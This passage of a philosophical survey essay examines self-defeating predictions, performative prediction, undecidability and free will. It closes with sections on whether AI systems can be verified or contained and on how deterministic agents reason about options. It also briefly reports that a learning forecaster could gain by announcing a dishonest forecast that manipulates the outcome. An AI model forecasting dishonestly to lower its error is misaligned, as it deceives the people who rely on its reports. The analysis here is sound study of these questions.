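| Always chooses 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fatalist | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Contrapredictive | 1 | 0 | None |

Rummens and Cuypers introduce the fatalist for contrast, an agent that does whatever it hears it will do. Its equation is P = P, so any prediction is correct. They regard this as an exception and expect that equations of the form P = f(P) generally have no solution.

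Three of the four agents in the table allow a correct prediction, so that seems too pessimistic. If there are n options and we pick the agent's response to each possible prediction at random, the probability that no prediction is correct is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is 25% for two options and about 35% for ten, and it never exceeds 37%. So an agent that reacts to predictions doesn't always defeat them. Of the four agents, only the contrapredictive one makes every prediction wrong.

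Many forecasts avoid the problem because they have a negligible effect on the outcome. A computer calculating Jupiter's orbit exerts a gravitational pull on the planet, but the pull is far too weak to make the calculation wrong.

### An agent that works out the prediction itself

The best-known early version of the paradox is in the philosopher Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behaviour* (1965). In it, nobody tells the agent the prediction. The agent has the same information as the predictor and can do the same calculations, so it works out what the predictor will write and does the opposite. Rummens and Cuypers point out that this again gives A = not-P. The prediction no longer causes the action, but the two have common causes, because the agent must have gathered information about the predictor.

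The trick doesn't work against an external predictor. In that case, P* is determined only by the requirement that P* = A, so an agent that did the opposite of P* would have to satisfy A = not-A, which is impossible.

In the example with a default, the available information implies the action, which is 1. This contradicts Scriven's conclusion that the available information must imply either a false prediction or none at all. Rummens and Cuypers think Scriven confused what the information implies with what someone inside the situation can deduce and announce without changing the outcome.

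Several critics, including the philosopher David Lewis and the statistician I. J. Good, treated Scriven's version as a race. The predictor forecasts the choice, the agent works out the forecast and changes its mind, the predictor allows for that, and whoever calculates faster wins. Rummens and Cuypers end the race by requiring the predictor to make its prediction early enough for the agent to respond. Otherwise, a fast predictor could win by waiting until the agent could no longer react, which hardly counts as predicting.

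### Is a choice logically open to the person making it?

Popper and Donald MacKay made related arguments before Scriven. In 1950, Popper argued that even in classical physics no machine could fully predict its own future, partly because it could not contain a complete and up-to-date description of itself. From 1960 on, MacKay used a similar idea to defend freedom. Suppose that brains are as mechanical as clockwork, and that a computer predicts someone's decision from a brain scan. The prediction may be correct as long as the person doesn't hear it. But hearing and believing it would change their brain, and the scan was of a brain without that belief. MacKay concluded that the choice is logically indeterminate for the person making it, meaning that until they choose, there is no prediction they would be bound to accept as correct, even if observers can predict the choice perfectly.

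The physicists P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans criticised this in 1970, in an analysis that Syrakos considers the clearest so far. MacKay counts a prediction as true only if it would be true whether or not the person heard and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers find this implausible, because hearing and believing the prediction may help cause the action.

A prediction can also change someone's brain without changing their decision. Someone who plans to help a neighbour mend a shed tomorrow may have no reason to change their plans after hearing a prediction that they will help. The same point weakens a recent argument in MacKay's style. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* imagines a man called Peter who reads a prediction of his own decision on a monitor. It argues that reading the prediction gives his brain new information, so the prediction rests on an outdated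 description of his brain and he can always contradict it. But if the original description included the monitor and Peter's tendency to look at it, a competent prediction would already allow for his reading it. Such a prediction can be correct if P = f(P) has a solution for Peter, and it has none only if he is contrary enough.

### Does the predictor lack information?

Because a contrapredictive device is easy to build, some philosophers infer that an all-knowing predictor can't exist inside the universe, and try to explain why. Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that such a predictor could never have enough information. In Newton's physics, a list of facts about the past determines what happens next only if it is complete, because a body missing from the list might exert a force. An observer inside the universe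 can collect facts forever without learning that the list is complete. In special relativity, influences that cannot have reached the predictor yet may still reach the device before it acts, as the starlight reached Mary and kept her outdoors.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone inside the universe could be Laplace's demon. It explains less convincingly why predictions of the device fail. Ismael's example is a box that flashes red when it receives the prediction "green", and green when it receives "red". Nobody needs to know about distant stars to understand the box, and more information would not help anyone predict it. Ismael recognises this in the second half of the argument. Every way of calculating the device's output requires knowing the prediction, so the predictor would first have to predict its own prediction.

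Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the predictor does not need to know the complete state of the universe, because it might guess that state correctly. Dorst also describes a miniature universe, a grid of cells with clearly marked edges, where an inhabitant could learn the whole state by visiting every cell. If the inhabitant has the right state and laws and calculates correctly, the prediction should be true. But it will be false if someone enters it into a contrapredictive device, and a lack of knowledge does not explain why.

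### Are the laws of nature still open?

Dorst thinks the predictor must be wrong about the laws of nature, and that this supports a Humean view of them. On this view, laws are patterns in everything that ever happens, and do not make any of it happen. Dorst compares a law to a melody, which depends on all its notes, including those still to come, and does not produce them. The history of the universe includes the predictor's announcement and the device's response. If the predictor had the right initial state and calculated correctly but still got a false result, the laws it used cannot be the correct summary of that history.

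On the rival view, the laws already exist and govern what happens, so it seems mysterious that a future device would prevent anyone from guessing them correctly now. In Dorst's example, Avi has made an educated guess at the laws and at the state of the universe at some past time. A colleague, Trey, plans to build a contrapredictive device, use Avi's guess to calculate which light it will turn on, and enter the result into the device. Dorst thinks Avi should lose confidence in the guess on hearing of this plan, even though the plan has no obvious connection with the laws or the past.

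For the Humean solution to work, Dorst has to add that the future doesn't exist yet, which is hard to reconcile with relativity. If the future already existed, so would the complete history that the laws summarise, and the predictor could guess the laws after all. Ismael defended a Humean solution in a 2016 book before turning to the argument about information.

Avi can also doubt that Trey can finish the calculation. Syrakos shows why with the example of a computer in a sealed room, where a row of dominoes is about to fall. The computer must predict whether the last domino will fall, and announce its prediction by using a mechanical arm to put a heavy block in one of two slots. If it predicts that the domino will fall, it must put the block in the slot where it props the domino up, and if it predicts that the domino will stand, it must use the other slot, which lets the domino fall. To make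 the prediction, the computer simulates everything in the room, including itself.

The simulation stops when the arm is due to move, because the arm's movement depends on a result that the simulation has not reached. If the computer assumes that the domino will fall, the simulated arm puts the block in the first slot and the domino stands. If it assumes that the domino will stand, the domino falls. Even with perfect information about the laws and the state of the room, the computer will alternate between the two answers forever.

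Trey's calculation has the same structure, because the world that Trey is simulating includes Trey, the calculation and the device. Avi's guess about the laws may be correct, but Trey can't both derive the right colour from it and enter that colour. Dorst suggests that a predictor who cannot do the calculation might guess its result. But a guessed colour will be wrong because the device does the opposite, and Dorst agrees that this isn't mysterious. So the argument gives little support to the Humean view, although there may be other reasons to hold it.

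### Is it a matter of computation?

According to Takács, the philosopher Victor Gijsbers argues in *The Paradox of Predictability* (2023) that the important question is whether the agent can carry out the predictor's procedure, not whether the predictor is inside or outside the universe. If the agent can, it will carry out the procedure and then do the opposite of the result, so even a disembodied demon that relied on the same procedure would fail. Gijsbers compares this to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no general method can answer for all programs.

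Syrakos replies that the halting problem concerns what a program will do in unlimited time, whereas the device acts at a known time. This reply seems right for an agent with a deadline. An agent that must act by noon can only carry out procedures that it can finish by noon. A demon outside the universe can take as many steps as it likes and trace everything the agent does until then, including the agent's attempts to imitate the demon. But Gijsbers is right that being outside the universe doesn't help a predictor whose procedure is short enough for the agent to finish in time.

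Gijsbers also has a plausible explanation of why the puzzle still feels like a paradox. We tend to think that predicting rationally is up to us, whatever our surroundings, but the device shows that circumstances can prevent it. Syrakos makes a similar point by rewriting the instructions in the domino example without the word "predict". The computer must then arrange that either the block props up the domino and the domino falls, or the block leaves it unsupported and it stands. Nobody would be surprised that the computer can't do that.

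### What follows for free will

Syrakos, who would like libertarianism to be true, argues that an agent's ability to defy any prediction does not show that it is free. A box with two buttons and two bulbs can defy a prediction if someone crosses the wires, and people may defy predictions in the same way, because of how their brains are wired. The box defies predictions reliably because it is deterministic. If its behavior sometimes departed from its wiring, a prediction might come true.

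Rummens and Cuypers agree that unpredictability is not enough for freedom. They don't think it is necessary either, since the person who helps the neighbour as predicted can still do so freely. Takács disagrees and counts an action as free only if no predictor could have calculated it in advance, which would make people less free the better their friends understood them.

Rummens and Cuypers suggest that the paradox may matter to compatibilists in a smaller way. Unlike the device, people do not defy every prediction, but they might defy one if they learned that the predictor wanted to manipulate them or that the prediction relied on a biological urge they did not want to act on. Rummens and Cuypers call this ability to accept or defy a prediction take-it-or-leave-it control. It is entirely deterministic, and a program could have it. It is a useful example for compatibilists who look for freedom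 in how a decision responds to reasons. It does not support libertarianism, because the person's reaction to the prediction still follows from the past and the laws of nature.

### A prediction in a sealed envelope

Aaronson uses a contest between a person and a predictor to ask whether anyone could learn to predict people. One objection is that people could always do the opposite of what is predicted. He replies that the predictor can seal its written prediction in an envelope and open it only after the person has acted. The action then no longer depends on P, so P = A can have a solution even for the most contrary agent. In the example with a default, S₁ could seal a 1 in an envelope and show S₂ the 0, and the sealed prediction would be correct.

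Any agent that reads a prediction and does the opposite, such as Syrakos's short program, can defeat a prediction it is shown. To also defeat predictions sealed in an envelope, an agent must have some feature that the predictor cannot find out or calculate. Aaronson suggested that this feature might be freebits.

Sealing a prediction in an envelope doesn't help if the agent can work out what the prediction is, as Scriven's agent does. The predictor also has to avoid giving the prediction away by its behaviour. If the predictor starts to clear up before the agent has knocked anything over, the agent may notice and infer what was predicted.

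Keeping forecasts secret would also defeat the purpose of many of them. A polling company publishes its figures, and a bank that thinks a customer is unlikely to repay a loan may charge more interest. Ismael (2025), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, calls the effect of such forecasts interference, and distinguishes it from ignorance and disturbance. Opening a fridge to see whether the light is on disturbs the light, but it was either on or off beforehand. When an election forecast changes how people vote, there is no result independent of the forecast for it to match. A forecaster who has to publish can only look for a forecast that will be right once people have heard it.

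### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Suppose that a traffic service announces the probability p that a certain driver will take the bridge to work. The driver dislikes traffic and being predictable, so a higher figure makes them less likely to take it. Let f(p) be the probability that they take the bridge after hearing p, and suppose that

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

If the service announces 0.8, the true probability falls to 0.32. If it corrects the forecast to 0.32, the probability rises to 0.608. A forecast is self-confirming if it is correct once the agent has heard it, which means that p = f(p). Here

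p = 0.8 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.8 and p = 0.5.

If the service announces 0.5, the driver will take the bridge with a probability of exactly 0.5.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954) used this idea to show that public forecasts can be correct even if people react to them. Simon's example was an election in which voters join the side that is ahead in the forecast, or rally to the one that is behind. The argument requires f to be continuous, which means that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the response. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because f(0) is at least 0, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere from p = 0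 to p = 1, and at that point p = f(p).

If f has a jump, there may be no such point. Suppose a more contrary driver takes the bridge with probability 0.9 if the announced figure is below 0.5, and with probability 0.1 if it is 0.5 or higher. No forecast is correct, because any forecast below 0.5 makes the probability 0.9 and any other makes it 0.1. This driver is a version of the contrapredictive agent that makes probability forecasts wrong as well as plain predictions. A jump doesn't always rule out a correct forecast. If the driver tossed a fair coin to decide on hearing exactly 0.5, that forecast would be correct.

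Real agents may not have perfectly sharp thresholds, since nobody can tell 0.5 from 0.4999999. In that case f is continuous and a self-confirming forecast exists, but it may be useless. Suppose the driver's probability falls in a straight line from 0.9 at p = 0.499 to 0.1 at p = 0.501. Announcing exactly 0.5 would be correct, but announcing a number only 0.001 higher or lower would be wrong by about 0.4. A public forecaster therefore needs to know how strongly people will react to the forecast, and the steeper the reaction, the more precise that knowledge has to be.

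### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers now study the same problem under the name performative prediction, from a 2020 paper of that title by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt. Companies often use a model's predictions to make decisions, and those decisions change the data the model is meant to predict. For example, if a bank charges customers more because its model classifies them as risky, the higher payments may cause some of them to default. Engineers usually respond by retraining the model on newer data each time the data change.

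For the traffic service, retraining means announcing f(p) after observing the response to p. Starting at 0.8, the forecasts are 0.8, 0.32, 0.608, 0.435, 0.539 and so on. Each is 0.6 times as far from 0.5 as the one before, so they converge to 0.5. If the driver's response were f(p) = 1 − p, the self-confirming forecast would still be 0.5, but retraining from 0.8 would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not change too much when the model changes. For a yes-or-no outcome and squared error, retraining converges if the slope of f always stays between −c and c for some c less than 1.

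They also distinguished a model that is stable, meaning that retraining would not change it, from one that is optimal, meaning that it has the smallest error once its own effects are counted. The two can be far apart. Suppose that an agent likes to live up to expectations, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The stable and self-confirming forecast is 0.6. If the action counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the expected squared error is

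f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²,

which for this agent simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p. It is 0.24 for the self-confirming forecast of 0.6, but only 0.2 for a forecast of 1. That forecast is dishonest, because the true probability after it is 0.8. It has the smaller error because it makes the agent more predictable.

A program that learns to reduce its average error, and whose training takes account of its influence on events, could therefore learn to announce 1. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues found that the scoring rules which normally reward honest forecasts generally stop doing so when forecasts affect outcomes. If a forecast's influence is limited, one can design rules for yes-or-no questions that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to a self-confirming one. They proved that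 this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers.

A forecaster predicting the driver with the sharp threshold can still be right on average. If the forecast is 0.49 on half of the days and 0.51 on the other half, it averages 0.5. The driver takes the bridge with probability 0.9 on the 0.49 days and 0.1 on the 0.51 days, so they take it on about half of all days. This matches the average forecast, even though each forecast differs from the driver's actual probability by about 0.4. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo proved that forecasters can always achieve a statistical form of accuracy with an efficient method, however their forecasts influence events.

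He also showed that such forecasts are often undesirable. For example, the bank's customer might default with probability 0.1 when the bank's estimate is below 0.5 and the interest is low, and with probability 0.9 when the estimate and the interest are higher. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would then both be correct. Accuracy gives the bank no reason to choose 0.1, though both the bank and the customer would probably be better off with it.

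## Decisions that are determined but cannot be computed in advance

For some questions about what agents will do, there is no general method for working out the answer, even if the forecaster has each agent's complete code and input and keeps the prediction secret so that it affects nothing.

### An agent that waits for a program to stop

For any computer program M and input w, there is an agent B(M, w) that runs M on w and does nothing else until M stops. The agent presses a button if M stops, and never presses it if M runs forever. M and w determine whether the agent presses the button, so every replay would have the same result.

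For example, M might test the odd numbers in order and stop at the first one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. The even number 6 has this property, since 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Mathematicians have asked for centuries whether any odd number does, and anyone who could predict this agent would know the answer.

Suppose an algorithm could take the description of any agent of this kind and always report correctly, in finite time, whether the agent will ever press the button. We could then determine whether any program stops on any input by building B(M, w) and applying the algorithm to it. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

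The usual proof uses a program that, like the contrapredictive agent, does the opposite of what is predicted. Suppose that a program H always reports correctly whether a program P stops on an input x. We can then write a program D that takes the text of a program P, uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H reports that it stops, and stops if H reports that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists, and no algorithm predicts every button-pressing agent.

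If an agent eventually presses the button, running it for long enough will confirm this. Running it can't confirm that it never will, because an agent that has done nothing for a billion steps might still press the button on the next one.

For any single agent, either a very short program that prints "it will press" or one that prints "it will not" gives the correct prediction. But no single method can pick the right answer for every agent in the family.

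### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to properties of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. According to Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks Q. (If it has Q, the same argument works for the property of lacking Q.) Choose a program G that has Q. For any program M and input w, build a new program that runs M on w and then, if M stops, runs G on its own input. If M stops, the new program computes the same thing as G and so has Q. If M never stops, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks Q. An algorithm that could decide which programs have Q could therefore solve the halting problem.

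Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem concerns a machine's behaviour, not its code. For example, one can easily check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

### Deadlines and limited memory

Both proofs allow for every possible program, with as much time and memory as it needs. They no longer apply if the agent has a deadline, as Syrakos pointed out, because a predictor can run a copy of the agent for as many steps as the agent could take by then. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, treats a failure to answer by the deadline as a "no", and agrees that this makes every decision computable.

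A deterministic machine with n bits of memory and no further input has at most 2ⁿ states. If it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will go through the same cycle forever. A predictor can therefore always find out in principle whether the machine stops, by simulating it for up to 2ⁿ steps. In practice, this can take too long, because even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

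Even tiny machines can be hard to predict. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) mentions a Turing machine with only five working states that stops after 47,176,870 steps. At the time, about 40 other machines of that size seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration completed the proof in 2024, even though there is no general method for deciding whether a machine will stop.

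### How much time a predictor needs

If a deadline makes a decision computable, the next question is whether anyone can compute it before the agent acts. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, is that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Lloyd adapts the proof to what he calls deciders, programs that have to answer yes or no within a time limit T, which may grow with the length of the program and the question. Number all the deciders and all the questions, and put their answers in a table, which might begin like this:

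| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | **no** |

Reversing the answers on the diagonal gives no, no, yes and so on. A decider that gave these answers would differ from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and likewise from every other decider, so it cannot be in the table. But if a general method could work out every entry within the time limit, a program could use it to give the reversed answers within the limit, and that program would have to be in the table. Any general method of predicting the deciders must therefore sometimes take longer than they do.

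Aaronson uses the theorem to show that this gives an agent little protection against prediction, because a predictor needs only slightly more computing time than the agent. A standard way of simulating T steps of another program takes about T log₂ T steps, times a constant. For a trillion steps, the logarithm is only about 40, so a predictor with a fast enough computer would finish before the agent.

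The theorem shows only that a method which works for every decider must be slow for some of them. It doesn't support Lloyd's stronger conclusion, that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the person making it. Lloyd himself gives a counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he used to study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

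### Processes without a shortcut

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method of predicting its state after many steps is much faster than carrying out the steps. A planet's orbit is reducible to a good approximation, because we can use Kepler's laws to calculate its position on a distant date without tracing its path until then. The idea is hard to make exact. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) reports a definition by Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye, under which a function f is irreducible if every efficient program for f(n) essentially has to compute f(1) through f(n − 1) as well. It isn't clear how many functions meet this definition.

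Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each step, a rule sets every cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Some soon settle into a fixed or repeating pattern, while others produce patterns that look random. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation a computer can, so some questions about its future are undecidable.

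But physicists rarely need every detail of a system. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simpler descriptions of all 256 elementary cellular automata. They divided the cells into blocks of N and replaced each block with one coarse cell. The simpler description works if running the original rule for N steps and then replacing the blocks always gives the same result as replacing the blocks first and then running a new rule for one step. They found such a description for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with the versions of them that swap left with right or 0 with 1.

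Rule 146 shows the benefit of this. Under it, a cell becomes 1 if the values of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour are 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 0. The result looks random. But if a coarse cell is 1 only when all three cells in its block are 1, the coarse cells follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1, so solid runs of 1s shrink. In the original pattern, a run loses one cell from each end at every step, so a run of 1,001 cells will have 1,001 − 2 × 400 = 201 left after 400 steps. One can calculate this without working out the rows in between.

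Many of the 240 rules were simple to begin with, and a coarse description can be as complicated as the original, so the figure does not mean that 240 irreducible processes turned out to be predictable. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible, and its simple coarse description is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the block 01010, so a coarse cell that is 1 only for that block is always 0 after the first step. Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. To get a case that was certain, Israeli and Goldenfeld had to combine two rules. Each cell of the combined automaton holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The automaton as a whole is irreducible, but its digits are easy to predict. This example is contrived, but it proves that a process with no overall shortcut can still have features that can be predicted with one.

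*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) uses a faster search to extend the work from blocks of up to four cells to blocks of up to seven. It reports 56 more cases in which one elementary rule is a coarse description of another. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale.

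A prediction of the overall result may leave out the detail someone needs. For example, a person who can't predict a strong chess program's moves can still predict that it will beat a beginner, but this doesn't help them predict its opening move.

### A complete description of the parts

In physics, a property of the whole can also be undecidable from a description of the parts. One such property is the spectral gap of a material, which is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) studies what happens to this gap as a square grid of quantum particles grows without limit, with the same few matrices describing how each particle interacts with its neighbours. In a gapped system, the gap stays above some fixed size, and in a gapless one, the possible energies eventually form a continuous range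 starting from the lowest.

For every whole number n, one can construct interactions that make the grid's lowest-energy state encode a computer running on the input n. If the computer halts, the system has a gap of at least 1, and if it never halts, the system is gapless. Therefore, no algorithm can always determine from a complete description of the interactions whether the system has a gap. For some of these systems, the existence of a gap can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

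This resembles Broad's emergence, except that his archangel lacked a law of nature. Here the interactions determine whether there is a gap without any further law, but there is no general way to derive the answer from them.

The result also depends on the grid being infinite, because the gap of any finite grid can be found with a finite calculation. Extrapolating from finite grids fails because a grid might look gapless at every size physicists test and then suddenly have a gap of 1 above some larger size, and no algorithm can work out that size in general. Cubitt and colleagues add that their models are highly artificial and that they don't know whether small changes would spoil the result.

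Later researchers proved a similar theorem for chains of particles, but there small changes do matter. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, showed that adding an arbitrarily weak term to each particle's energy makes the question decidable for the original family of chains. The grid and chain theorems both concern finite systems of growing size, whose edges can affect the gap. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, defined the gap for an infinite chain with no edges and proved that whether it has a gap is still undecidable, although an algorithm can calculate ever tighter upper limits on the gap. If the gap is known to be either zero or at least 1, these limits will eventually confirm a gap of zero. No general method will always confirm that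 there is a gap, just as none will always confirm that an agent never presses its button.

Brains and computers are finite, so none of this shows that their decisions are underivable from their parts.

### Does uncomputability make an agent free?

Wolfram suspects that irreducible computation in the brain is the origin of the "apparent freedom of human will". According to Krumm and Müller, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord replied that explaining why the will seems free does not show that it is. Lloyd is careful about this. His Turing test for free will is only meant to identify those who are likely to believe they have it, and they administer it to themselves:

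1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I reach my decisions by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth will probably believe that they have free will. Lloyd thinks that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying.

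Lloyd excludes the thermostat, partly because it is a finite automaton with only two states. A smartphone's operating system passes, but only because he assumes that someone can add memory whenever it needs more. With fixed memory, a phone is also a finite automaton, though one with vastly more states. The halting problem then no longer applies, and Lloyd has to rely on his argument about time limits. That argument shows that a decider can't answer every question about its own decisions in time, but it may still be able to answer many of them. For example, someone who orders the same dish every week can know what they will have for lunch.

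Krumm and Müller doubt that the speed of a prediction has anything to do with freedom. They imagine a cook, John, who on some mornings remembers his late wife and makes a particular omelette. One night, scientists scan his apartment, start simulating it on a computer, and lock the computer in a safe. The computer might predict the omelette before breakfast or not finish until the afternoon, but whether John chose freely can hardly depend on when it finishes.

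Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether every successful simulation of John has to include something that corresponds to his thoughts about his wife. If it does, those thoughts are a source of his decision even in a deterministic world. They call this computational sourcehood and conjecture that most programs have it, but they have not managed to prove a precise version. The idea is promising for compatibilists, and it doesn't require John to be unpredictable.

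Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, propose a libertarian theory of free will. They treat free will as a third kind of causation, neither deterministic nor random, that works by an uncomputable process in an "extra-physical" part of the agent. They argue that no algorithm can predict every agent, since one could build an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts.

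This shows that no single predictor works for all agents, but not that any particular agent's choices come from an uncomputable process. The agents in the proof are ordinary programs. No record of a person's life could reveal such a process either, because a program can reproduce any finite list of choices, as with Hadley's machines. According to the paper, experiments could never demonstrate free will of this kind.

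Their model of a decision also reintroduces chance. A number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far someone follows reason when it conflicts with desire. A saint has an α of 1 and always does good, whereas a "conscientious criminal" with an α of 0.5 does good half the time. The criminal's choices have a definite probability, so they are random, and the luck objection applies to them as it does to Alice's.

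### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, presents a theorem that every autonomous agent has some undecidable feature. An agent counts as autonomous if it meets three conditions:

- Its internal state does not depend only on its immediate inputs.
- It generates actions partly from its own internal logic.
- It can both read from its environment and write to it.

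A simple robot vacuum cleaner could meet all the conditions in Azadi's definition of autonomy. Suppose it alternates between turning left and right when it hits a wall. Its next turn depends on its memory of the last one, and it both senses the room and changes it by removing dirt. Yet if the cleaner and the room together have finitely many possible states, an algorithm can work out whether they will ever reach any given state, so nothing about the cleaner's future is undecidable.

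The proof avoids such cases by adding assumptions that are not in the definition. It assumes that the agent can achieve "arbitrary goals", can use its environment as unlimited memory, and has the internal logic of a universal computer. The definition requires only some internal logic. The proof therefore shows only that some autonomous agents could perform any computation in an unlimited environment. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources.

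Undecidability is not a sign of autonomy either, since rule 110 has it and only updates a row of digits. The theorem also doesn't support Azadi's further claim that AI systems can never have genuine agency, however complex they are, because an ordinary computer with unlimited storage could do everything the proof requires of an agent.

### Checking what an AI system will do

Several researchers have used the same mathematics to argue that nobody can guarantee an AI system's safety. Alfonseca and colleagues consider a program that runs another program T on an input I and then harms people. The combined program does harm only if T halts on I, so, as with the button-pressing agent, an algorithm that could recognise every harmful program would solve the halting problem. They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, by checking in advance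 whether its actions will be harmful.

A developer, however, only has to judge the programs it might release, not every possible program, and it can refuse to release any it cannot check. Suppose a checker approves an agent only if its code contains no instruction for pressing the button and the agent has no way to change its code or get anyone else to press the button. Rice's theorem does not prevent the checker from searching for that instruction, because the theorem is about what programs do, and the search only examines their code. The checker will reject some harmless agents, including any that would press the button only after an endless program stopped, but it will never approve an agent that presses the button.

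Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They note that engineers already prove the correctness of restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. They think a superintelligence working on problems such as epidemics and poverty could not be restricted in this way, but they don't prove it. A programming language that can express any program can also express programs with a time limit on every task, and how much a system would lose with such limits is an open question.

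According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that designers should use only AI architectures that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita grants that one can in principle check a single, fixed, finite system, though in the worst case the check would take far too long. He objects that this is not enough for a system that rewrites itself, because no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next change.

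Designers could respond by testing each new version before it replaces the old one, without having to foresee all later versions. They could also require every new version to come with a proof of its safety, which is much easier to check than to find. Gumbau Mezquita discusses measures like these and regards them as sacrifices, because each gives up some generality, speed or certainty. That description is fair, but it implies that designers face a trade-off rather than an impossibility.

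Verifying a program may take a lot of work, even if it always halts within a second. A program that reads 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100 has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, too many to test. A proof has to use some regularity in how the program works, and a designer who wants a proof may have to build the program around such a regularity. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) says that some restricted systems may be easy to verify, but that a general procedure for certifying an AI system for open-ended use is unlikely.

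According to the paper, written principles also shift part of the problem to writing the principles. Someone has to state what the system must not do before anyone can prove that it won't do it. This is easy for a rule about a button, but nobody has defined harm precisely enough for a proof.

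## Agents that reason about their own choices

Even a deterministic chess program has to examine moves it will not make. An agent that knows its own source code also has to treat its choice as open while it is choosing. This is harder for such an agent, because it may be able to prove that it will not take one of its options.

### Options for a deterministic program

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, credits chess programs with a basic form of free will. In his account, an agent first lists the available actions and works out the result of each, then takes the action whose result it prefers.

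His example is greedy John, who will have $2 million if he does A₁ and $1 million if he does A₂. Write Result(a, s) for the situation that follows if John does a in situation s. This function gives a result for both actions, so it leaves open which one John will take. A second rule settles that:

Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if John prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

John always prefers to be richer, so he does A₁. The first stage resembles a nondeterministic machine's list of permitted moves, but it is part of a deterministic process. McCarthy (2000) had earlier expressed the idea as "I can, but I won't".

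On McCarthy's account, free will depends on an agent's structure and not only on its behaviour. One program for noughts and crosses might compare the results of its possible moves, and another might look up each position in a table. They could play identically, but only the first would have free will in this sense. McCarthy suggests testing whether apes have it by letting an ape use a lever to drop a prize to the left or right. Six adjustable baffles then deflect the prize towards the ape or a rival. The baffles have 2⁶ = 64 possible settings. If an ape that had practised on 32 of them could manage the rest without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it can foresee where the prize will go. The test would be good evidence but not proof, because the ape might have found some simpler rule instead.

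### What "could" means

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, gives a similar account of the word "could". A simple planning program starts from its present state and labels every state it finds a way to get to as reachable. If it can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, it labels San Francisco and Berkeley reachable, even if it ends up staying at home. Yudkowsky thinks "I could do it" expresses this label and is short for "I could do it if I wanted to". In this sense, someone standing near a cliff could jump, even if their brain state makes it physically impossible for them to want to.

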